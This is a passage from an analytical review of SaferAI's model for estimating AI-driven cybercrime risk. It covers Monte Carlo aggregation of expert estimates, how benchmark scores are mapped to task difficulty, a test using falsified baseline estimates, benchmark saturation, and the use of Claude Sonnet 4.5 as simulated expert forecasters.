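The researchers use a Monte Carlo simulation to account for the experts' uncertainty. In each round, a program picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range and multiplies the values. Many rounds produce a spread of possible losses. Each round uses only one expert because someone who is pessimistic about one quantity may well be pessimistic about the others.

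For quantities such as damage, the average of an expert's range is

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where m is the most likely value and a and b are the limits that best fit the expert's answers. If the most likely damage is $0.5 million and the limits are $0.2 million and $2.8 million, the average is about $0.83 million. A small chance of very high damage therefore raises the expected loss well above the most likely one.

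Applying the simulation to a real AI model requires another approximation, because models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best available BountyBench result was for OpenAI's Codex, which had found the flaws in the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. Codex had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones, so the estimates describe a hypothetical model with quite different abilities.

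In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the AI models of 2025 than without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

### The test with falsified estimates

Experts also review the baseline, and SaferAI tested whether this review would catch errors. The researchers gave a cybersecurity expert a ransomware scenario with 12 probabilities. They had changed three of these and rewritten the reasons for them to fit the false numbers.

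| Step of the attack | Original | False | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code on the victim's computers | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, maybe 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | Also a little high |
| Collecting files to steal | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for the attacker |

The reviewer objected to all three, each time arguing for a value closer to the original estimate. Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cybersecurity.

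The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for that conclusion. A reviewer who catches only half of such errors would still catch all three one time in eight. The researchers had also warned the expert that the scenario might contain false values, which probably made him more suspicious than usual.

The paper prints his comments only on the three false estimates, so readers can't tell how many of the nine genuine ones he also objected to. Judging a reviewer requires a count of these false alarms, just as judging an economic indicator does. If he objected only to the three false estimates, the result is impressive, since someone picking three of the 12 at random would find the right three once in 220 tries. If he objected to nine of the 12, he would have had a 38 percent chance of including all three by luck.

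The reviewer's alternative of 60 percent for the first step lies between the original and the false figure. This may simply have been his opinion, or the false figure may have influenced him. Murray and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest having several experts build their own models before trying to agree. A precaution that takes less work is to ask reviewers for their own estimates first, as Gennatas and colleagues did.

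Even a perfect result would show only that the reviewer agreed with the researchers. The researchers had marked the sources for all three original estimates as weak, so those estimates could also be wrong. The test also covered only baseline probabilities, not the choice of benchmarks. Researchers could test that choice by adding a few irrelevant benchmarks to a list and seeing whether experts in several fields reject them.

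### Popularity, saturation and missing outcomes

Citations measure how popular a benchmark is among researchers, but they don't show that its scores rise before attacks increase. Popularity doesn't guarantee quality either, since SWE-bench Verified was very popular while many of its tests were faulty. Murray and colleagues reasonably use popularity only as a sign of quality and judge relevance separately. But none of their six requirements covers whether a benchmark has ever predicted anything. Any early warning comes from the experts, who estimate the risk posed by models that don't exist yet.

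Murray and colleagues propose studying how experts' estimates change when they see a different benchmark. If the estimates stay low from the easiest task to the hardest, the benchmark may be a poor choice. In their study, the estimates rose more steeply across BountyBench's tasks than across Cybench's. They suggest that BountyBench may be more relevant or that its five tasks may just have covered a wider range of difficulty. This kind of test can show which benchmark experts find informative but, like the scores for conditional trees, it can't show whether the experts are right.

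Because benchmarks must be unsaturated, researchers also have to keep replacing them. On Cybench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 20 percent in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 55 percent by October. At that rate the benchmark had less than a year of use left. The experts' estimates refer to particular tasks, so a new benchmark requires new estimates. These can take each expert up to a month of part-time work for one scenario.

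Murray and colleagues reply that benchmarks still last longer than red-teaming results or uplift studies. They also plan to explore combining several indicators into one abstract measure of capability, similar to the Epoch Capabilities Index. If experts based their estimates on such a scale, researchers could replace a saturated benchmark without starting again. But experts would probably find it harder to imagine what a criminal could do with a model that scores 160 than with one that can solve a particular hacking task.

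The model's most serious weakness is that nobody can yet statistically check the link between benchmark scores and harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect a benchmark score to a change in any of their quantities. They defend their use of expert estimates by noting that the nuclear industry also relies on them where data are lacking. Controlled experiments would provide better evidence, but they are expensive, sometimes impossible and limited to existing models. For example, nobody can run a realistic trial in which a state's best hackers attack a weapons manufacturer with and without AI.

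The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail, whereas general-purpose AI systems operate in far more varied conditions. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and four of its 11 authors work at SaferAI, so the criticism comes partly from within the organization.

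SaferAI's researchers hope to test their predictions by registering forecasts before uplift studies take place and comparing them with the results. One of their models predicts that when AI saturates BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more double-extortion attacks, in which criminals steal a victim's files and encrypt them. Murray and colleagues think the increase should be large enough for security companies to notice.

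That is a proper prediction, but its success or failure could be hard to interpret. AI models and criminal methods are changing at the same time, and the estimates leave out improvements in defence. Criminals also change tactics for other reasons. The ransomware group Cl0p, once known for double extortion, now increasingly just steals files. If other groups do the same, double extortion could become rarer even while AI makes attacks more damaging. Counting all successful extortion attacks would avoid this particular problem.

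### Language models as stand-in experts

The nine human experts made estimates for only one scenario. For all nine scenarios, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make estimates as five different cybersecurity specialists, including an experienced tester who breaks into companies' systems with their permission. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

Both the human experts and the language model made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The language model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15 percent. Its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70 percent lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's.

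The close match on probabilities is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts and the language model both saw the baseline. Someone who repeated a baseline of 70 percent would be within 7 percent of an expert who said 75. A fair test would check whether the language model comes closer to the experts than repeating the baseline does.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human ones did. Murray and colleagues suspect that the five characters were too similar, though the agreement could also mean that they were right. Unlike in most human Delphi studies, a second round didn't improve the estimates. The language model sometimes gave a lower risk estimate for a harder task, even though it was told the imagined AI could solve all the easier ones too.

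In two scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk was lower with the AI of 2025 than with no AI. The language model's explanation was that current tools could mislead attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall came from the model's uncertainty ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline, so the lower estimates are not good evidence that AI makes attacks less harmful. In the earlier example, damage between $0.2 million and $2.8 million had an average of $0.83 million. Narrowing the limits to $0.3 million and $0.7 million lowers the average to $0.5 million, although the most likely value stays the same.

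In SaferAI's other checks, the language model gave similar answers whether it saw a model's results on Cybench or on BountyBench, with differences of at most 3.6 percentage points. Its estimates also closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts. This kind of consistency is necessary, but it doesn't establish that the estimates are accurate.

Murray and colleagues nevertheless expect language models to get better at forecasting. They argue that the models only have to match human experts to be useful, because the models are much faster and cheaper. This seems right about cost. With quick estimates, researchers could replace a saturated benchmark in days and cover many more scenarios.

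But matching human experts is a modest standard if the experts are unreliable. Jackson and colleagues say it is still difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from domain experts, and they list how to collect estimates and how to validate risk models among the field's open questions. They think progress will also depend on independent evaluation, more disclosure and institutions that keep the models up to date.

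SaferAI's researchers also want to test language models on questions with known answers. The yearly cybercrime losses reported to the FBI could supply some, if the model's training data end before the losses became public. Human experts could answer the same questions before the losses are published, which would show whether the models' or the experts' estimates deserve much weight.
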